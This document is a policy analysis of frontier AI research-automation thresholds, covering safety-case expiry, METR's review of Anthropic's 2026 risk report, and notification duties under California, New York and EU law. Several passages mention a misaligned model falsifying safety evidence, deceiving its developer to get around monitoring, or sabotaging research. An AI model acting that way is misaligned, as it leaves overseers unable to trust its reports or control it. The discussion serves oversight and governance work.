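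The contractor gap shows why, for the biological sub-claim, the developer needs evidence that each safeguard operates on every route to the model, as well as evidence that it works in tests. An argument based on the quality of Anthropic's filters would have been wrong for eleven months, even if its studies of them were sound.

The case should expire on a fixed date, so that it lapses even if nobody notices a problem. British offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years, but that interval is far too long for a technology that changes monthly. A case for AI should also expire early if one of the results in the last column of the table occurs, or if faster progress leaves too little time to install the next safeguard. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar, with indicators that staff track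 continuously and that prompt a revision when they cross a limit.

### How the biological claim fails when progress doubles

Suppose a developer's model is still far from being able to help expert teams build a new biological weapon. Staff estimate that effective compute would have to grow 6-fold before a model could do so. The developer claims it will have stronger filters in place before then.

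In Anthropic's illustrative baseline, a 6-fold gain takes 9.8 months. But the developer first has to spend perhaps two months on a study with human participants and then have outsiders review the case. METR took 52 days, or about 1.7 months, to review one section of Anthropic's February report. This timeline assumes that building the new filters takes another nine weeks, the time Anthropic needed after announcing Mythos Preview, and starts after the review ends.

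| | Baseline pace | Double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 6-fold gain | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Study and outside review | 3.7 months | 3.7 months |
| Time left once the review is done | 6.1 months | 1.2 months |
| Time needed for stronger filters | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Result | Ready with 4 months to spare | About a month too late |

The pace of progress only doubled, but the time left after the review fell by four fifths because the study and the review still take as long as before. The claim failed, even though every test result was correct, because the argument for it depended on the margin lasting longer than the study and the review.

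The same figures can be used to set an expiry date for the case. It should lapse when the time left before the danger level equals the time needed to install the next safeguard. At the baseline pace, the case would lapse 7.7 months after the study began, four months after the review ended. At double the pace, it would lapse after 2.8 months, before the outside reviewers had finished reading it.

The developer could still make the claim hold by building the filters during the study, which would make them ready with more than two months to spare. But it would then be paying for filters before the study showed whether they were needed. The 6-fold margin is the least reliable number here, as Anthropic found with its own fixed buffer, so a developer should use a range and plan for the low end.

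### METR's review of the February 2026 report

The best public test of an argument about automated research is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded in its February report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

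METR saw a good deal of material that the public did not. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, the staff survey questions and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. From an earlier review, METR also had five redacted passages and written replies to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's tests had already stopped producing clear results. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would mean a model was not as capable as an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set, it reached or approached the ceiling on most tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

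METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, but did not follow up in the same way with those whose answers implied less risk.
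- The title and wording told staff that the survey was for ruling a threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- METR's own trials had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

Anthropic had also reported that none of the five participants thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

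One of two larger gaps in the reasoning was that Anthropic had argued only that AI couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that progress might then speed up enormously. METR was right to point out this gap, because Anthropic's November declaration rested on acceleration without full automation.

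The other gap is in the link between AI research and the remaining risk domains. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy", meaning that if models couldn't automate AI research, they presumably couldn't automate dangerous research in other fields either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. METR had not investigated the question deeply because it lacked expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

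The pace of AI research is most useful as a proxy for other fields while AI is not dramatically speeding it up. Once it is, a developer can't cite slow AI research as a reason to expect slow progress in weapons research, and needs direct evidence from each field. Crossing the threshold therefore removes a premise that Anthropic had used for other fields, which is a more specific reason for a cross-domain case than the general worry about pace.

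METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been public for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field. That evidence is a sound basis for estimating risk, but the section would have failed as a safety case, because a developer can't use months of public experience to justify a release that hasn't happened yet.

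Anthropic made limited changes in response. METR expected it to correct the survey result and add that the improvements to the model's tools were "modest", and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. In that version, METR still objected to the coarse answers, the missing acceleration scenario and the unsupported proxy. METR had also recommended better leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic relied more on measures of pace in its August report.

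### Developers grade their own arguments

In the February report, Anthropic judged that its argument about sabotage by misaligned models was "sufficiently strong" to meet its own recommended standard. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always produce a "self-convincing safety case" if it wants one badly enough. He adds that even someone who trusts Anthropic to judge itself might not trust its competitors to judge themselves.

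In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

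The usual answer is that someone other than the developer must accept the safety case, as the offshore regulator does. Anthropic agrees in principle, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The government is the obvious candidate, but Mowshowitz raises a fair concern that a government able to veto any model could use that power as leverage over the company for other purposes.

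Private reviewers avoid that problem but have less power. METR found the miscounted answer and the missing scenario, which is good evidence that outside review improves an argument. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, although it did not do so or request any redactions. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. It also acknowledged that the methods it used in the 2025 pilot would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

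Leveson's problem needs a different remedy, since an outside reviewer still starts from the developer's argument. The company could pay a second team, with the same access to data, to write a case that the model is dangerous. A reviewer who reads both cases would be less likely to overlook a hazard that the developer never mentioned.

### When AI has produced the evidence

The possibility that a misaligned model has falsified the evidence is especially serious for a safety case, because the false evidence would make an unreliable case look strong.

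AI can also improve a safety case by finding flaws in it. Anthropic had Claude review the August report and published the review in it. The review raised the possibility that earlier training had made Anthropic's alignment tests less informative, and Mowshowitz shares this concern. When an AI reviewer finds a real flaw, the finding is useful even if people don't trust the reviewer, because they can check the flaw. The reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence, because they can't check any flaws it withheld.

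The structure of a safety case helps people decide what to verify. Suppose a case contains 200 results and AI has falsified one on which the whole argument depends. People who repeat 40 results at random have an 80 per cent chance of missing it. They are much more likely to find it if they first trace the argument and then repeat the few results that would overturn the top claim if false. The developer should therefore label each piece of evidence with who or what produced it, so that people know which decisive experiments to repeat.

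Requiring a safety case only works if people can still carry out and understand the experiments behind it. If a company's only evidence for a claim is an AI's analysis that nobody can follow, it should treat the claim as unsupported. This will become harder as research speeds up, but if safety cases could rely on such evidence, no one would bear the burden of proof.

### When the next model arrives before the case is finished

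METR's official review of the February report took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the report did not cover, had entered wide internal use ten days before the review began. Anthropic's evaluation reports on new models later averaged 33 days apart, so a review of that length would usually finish after the next model had arrived.

Developers can write their part much faster. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview the day it announced the model. Three days later, it corrected the report, partly to explain that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. In a safety case, showing that one part of the monitoring works is different from showing that the whole system does, and a reader under time pressure could easily miss the difference.

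A developer doesn't need a new case for every model. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models, and METR's 2025 pilot review examined an argument that extended to future models within a stated scope. If a case covers every model up to a certain capability level, staff only have to show that the next model is within that limit and that the safeguards still work. They could write the sections on weight security and internal monitoring once and update them separately.

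Preparation shortens the other steps. The second team could start on its opposing case while the model is still in training, and reviewers could agree beforehand on which results would be good enough. The trial with human participants would probably still be the slowest part.

If the case is still not ready, the developer has to wait. Supporters see this as the purpose of the requirement, because a company that can't explain why its next model is safe has learned something important. The best reply is Karnofsky's grey zone, where a company might wait for months because the science is immature, without any sign of danger, while less careful competitors catch up.

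How persuasive that is depends on what the company wants to do. If it wants to release a model that stays within the limits of an existing safety case, waiting for a new case would achieve little. If it wants to let a more capable model run its research largely unsupervised, a mistake could corrupt both the next model and the evidence about that model. A company could extend Google DeepMind's rule for high-risk internal deployment to every domain, and keep using its previous model for research until the safety case for the new model was ready.

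## Notifying governments

Tests, safeguards and safety cases all concern the developer's own models. If dangerous biological or cyber capabilities will arrive sooner, people outside the company also need to prepare, but most of them can't anticipate the change. A developer that crosses a research automation threshold could tell them through a confidential notice to a security or testing agency, a filing with a regulator, or a public announcement.

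### What each kind of notice makes possible

A confidential notice gives the most detail to the fewest people. The natural recipients are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the US Commerce Department's testing agency, and AISI in Britain. Either agency could test a model for biological and hacking skills while only the company's staff are using it, then privately warn the operators of power grids or hospitals. A channel already exists, because the US government signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Governments can also run tests that companies can't. OpenAI points out, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

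The preparations differ between domains. Software makers can often repair a flaw within weeks once they know about it, which is why Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos Preview. For biology, officials might review stocks of vaccines and treatments, and ask companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders more strictly. Some of those steps take much longer than fixing software, so an early warning may be more useful in biology even though AI's abilities there have grown more slowly.

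A filing with a regulator is more formal and leaves a dated record. A regulator with the power to impose penalties can ask whether the company followed its own framework. It can also compare figures that developers keep secret from one another.

A public announcement reaches people no agency would think to call, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. It also lets outside researchers challenge what the company says. But attackers and competitors will read it, so the company has to leave out much of the detail.

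### What the law requires

Current laws are poorly suited to research automation thresholds because they mostly require developers to report things that have gone wrong. Crossing a threshold changes what people should expect, usually before anything has gone wrong.

| Law | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
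| California, SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Two weeks |
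| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Crossing a research automation threshold does not in itself trigger any of these duties. New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline than California's but also focuses on incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that the Californian law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address.

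### California's reports on incidents and internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
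- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The list of reportable incidents does not include a doubling of the pace of research. It also omits a theft of weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone, although a warning would help most at that stage. A thief might spend months turning a stolen model into a more dangerous one, and the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident during that time.

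The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs the model at every step, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, even if the model contributes heavily.

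California is most likely to learn about a crossing from developers' summaries of risk from internal use. If a developer's assessment considers how faster research affects biological or cyber risk, the summary should mention it. Developers submit these summaries and their incident reports through a secure portal, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

But the law does not specify what a summary must contain. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not the summaries. It also allows the office to pass incident reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. So the summaries, which are the documents most likely to reveal a crossing, have no clear route to the federal agencies that could test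 the model or warn hospitals.

A three-month delay also matters more when research has sped up. In the earlier biological example, the danger level was 9.8 months away at the baseline pace and 4.9 months away at double that pace. Officials who learn of the crossing three months late would have 6.8 months left in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

The public sees little of this reporting. CalMatters (2025) reported that people can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions shared with lawmakers may omit what companies call trade secrets. The law also exempts the internal-use summaries from records requests.

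SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority that the company poses a specific and substantial danger, provided they have reasonable cause to believe it. However, the company itself doesn't have to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, and outside evaluators aren't protected from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. METR's researchers can see Anthropic's pace better than any other outsiders, but this law protects them less than it protects Anthropic's own safety staff.

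The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties. But California can also impose this penalty on a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework committed it to notifying the government, the state could enforce that commitment without a new law.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This review covers which models and companies the law applies to, but not what counts as an incident, so the legislature would have to address research automation separately.

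### Europe already requires notice of an expectation

The EU's compute rule is the closest legal precedent for reporting a crossing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Anthropic's declaration was also based on an expectation, so a rule on research automation could likewise cover expected crossings. The existing rule can't be used for this purpose because it measures computing power, while AI-assisted research also improves algorithms.

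The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, adds detailed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After the initial report, developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The code counts theft of model weights as a serious security breach, which developers must report within five days. This is better than California's rule because it applies even if no one has been hurt.

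The legal basis for reporting is less secure than these deadlines make it appear. Lawmakers wrote the act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, not for the general-purpose models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that wording could defeat the purpose of reporting, so courts should also consider purpose and context.

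A crossing might also lead OpenAI to update its report on a model. The company promises to do this for a model covered by the EU act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and uses within OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk. If OpenAI had accepted a biological risk on the assumption that research would continue at the old pace, a doubling of that pace would be a good reason for an update. But OpenAI decides whether its reasoning still holds, and only some models used solely inside the company fall under its framework.

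### What the companies promise

Of the three promises, only Google DeepMind's could apply directly to a research automation threshold. Section 5.2 of its framework applies when a model reaches any critical capability level, including those for AI research, but only if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google DeepMind then aims to share relevant information with governments where this would make frontier AI safer. The company may describe the model, its test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and commercial concerns.

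Because this excludes any model whose safeguards the company trusts, the notice is likely to come late. It wouldn't cover cases where the current model is safe but the next one will arrive sooner than expected, which is when a warning could most help biological and cyber defenders.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no notification requirement tied to research automation. When an incident occurs, the company checks whether the law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else outside the company. OpenAI designated this document as its framework under SB 53, so a commitment to notify would carry more legal weight there than in the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's self-improvement thresholds.

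Anthropic commits to telling policymakers how someone could use AI to cause biological harm and to sharing ideas for blocking those routes. This could help health officials decide which defences to build first. But the commitment applies only at the threshold for novel biological weapons, so faster research alone would not trigger it.

Anthropic previously pledged to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections above the ASL-2 standard, according to the Future of Life Institute's record of its 2025 policy. The pledge would have covered a model that could automate entry-level AI research, because the policy required ASL-3 security for such a model.

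Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement to share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", including biological and cyber ones, although the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. A competitor could therefore learn about a dangerous capability before any government does.

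### Proposals for wider disclosure

In its June proposal for federal law, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis, and for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Combining the two is sensible because a warning helps little if nobody can act on it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the proposal goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring regular Risk Reports and independent evaluators.

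In November, Amodei proposed a plan that went further. According to Parekh's summary, it would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. The timing of the assessments matters most for early warning, because they would cover internal models. If they also had to cover the pace of research and go to a government agency, they would provide most of what a separate notice could.

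Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law that displaced the state rules could remove California's internal-use summaries without replacing them.

On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and incidents. A common format would let countries without their own frontier companies receive warnings too. The compact is still a proposal, and the announcement does not tie disclosure to a research automation threshold.

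### A government that reviews models but resists regulation

The US government has become closely involved in frontier AI without creating a clear duty to notify it. In August, it met the leading companies to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework includes questions about research automation.

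On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. In November, however, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". A voluntary notice therefore looks much more achievable in Washington than a statutory one for now.

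### Leaks, races, and notices that nobody acts on

To prepare for more capable hacking, officials need to know roughly when a company's next model will arrive and what it may be able to do. They don't need to know how the company sped up its research, and a notice that explained this would be valuable to competitors and hostile states if an agency leaked it or spies stole it. A date is far less useful to a competitor than a training method, but forecasts of dates and capabilities are still sensitive, and Anthropic kept them out of METR's published study.

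Trade secrets therefore justify leaving details out of a notice, but not withholding the notice altogether. Under California's rule for published documents, a company may redact trade secrets but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. The same rule would work for confidential notices, which would need fewer redactions because fewer people would read them.

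News of faster research might also encourage governments to race. Officials who learn that a domestic company has pulled ahead could press it to go faster, and a rival state could respond by cutting safety work. This is a serious concern about any announcement, but Anthropic has already told every government in its filing that it expects faster progress. A confidential notice would mainly add information about biological and cyber consequences, where rival states share some interests. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. The two governments could extend it to warnings about future capabilities, though neither is likely to share forecasts that reveal its position in the race.

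Companies also have a more immediate reason not to notify governments. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company that expects a notice to lead to a blocked release has an incentive to conclude that it is just below the threshold. Karnofsky described similar pressure inside Anthropic when crossing a threshold would have meant a pause. The best protection is to require notice at an early, easily measured point, with no automatic penalty for giving it.

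Finally, governments may be unable to use the information they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, warned that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute counted roughly five frontier developers, so quarterly notices from all of them would total about 20 a year. A small team can read that many, but testing every model they describe would take far more people and computing power.

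California's Office of Emergency Services faces the same problem, because it mainly handles disasters. It has begun to gain expertise, since someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works there. Without such expertise, notices could do harm by letting a company claim it had warned the government when nobody there understood the warning.

### What a useful notice would contain

Anthropic made its determination public in a securities filing, which companies write to inform investors about business risks. Officials may have received more in private. But the filing gave no date by which hospitals, software makers or health agencies should be ready, and a developer that wasn't selling shares would have had no reason to publish such a filing. The table compares what defenders need with what Anthropic had made public by early December.

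| What the notice should contain | Why the recipient needs it | What Anthropic had made public |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold crossed, and whether the company observed or expects the change | To judge whether current models are already affected | It met the threshold based on expectation |
| The pace of progress, with a range | To adjust its own schedule | METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate |
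| When the next models will arrive, and their likely capabilities | To have defences ready in time | Pretraining of the next model won't start before January |
| How close models are to danger in biology and hacking | To decide what to prepare first | Test results, but no score that would mark the danger level |
| Internal models, who can use them, and with which filters | To assess theft and misuse by insiders | Some details, but no complete list |
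| Which safeguards are unfinished, and when they will be ready | To know when outside defences matter most | Security goals for July 2027 |

The third and fourth rows are the most important and the least complete. A company could supply much of the missing information without revealing how it trains its models. Suppose its staff think the current model would need a 6-fold gain in effective compute to reach a dangerous biological capability. That gain would take about 5.2 months at METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, using Anthropic's illustrative baseline. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of 3.5 to 6.5 months. A health agency could use that range to schedule its preparations, which it could not do if told only that the company had met its threshold.

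The company should also say how confident it is in the 6-fold figure, which is probably less certain than the pace. For hacking, it could describe the kinds of attack the model can't yet complete and promise to report the first success. This would be more useful than one forecast for both domains, because cyber capabilities have already jumped ahead of the general trend.

A company should notify governments when the threshold falls within its own range of estimates, before it formally declares the threshold crossed. Anthropic thought in August that it might already have exceeded a doubling. If it had sent a notice on the day it published that month's Risk Report, officials would have had it 88 days before the November filing. A false alarm would have wasted some of their planning time, and Anthropic could have corrected it in the next notice.

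The company should send the full version to a testing agency that can examine the models, with a copy to the regulator. At the same time, it should publish a shorter version with the pace, the expected dates and the domains most likely to change. It should update both whenever a new model materially changes the forecast, and at least every three months. Any of the three companies could write this into its framework under California law now, and the state could then fine that company for failing to send the notice.
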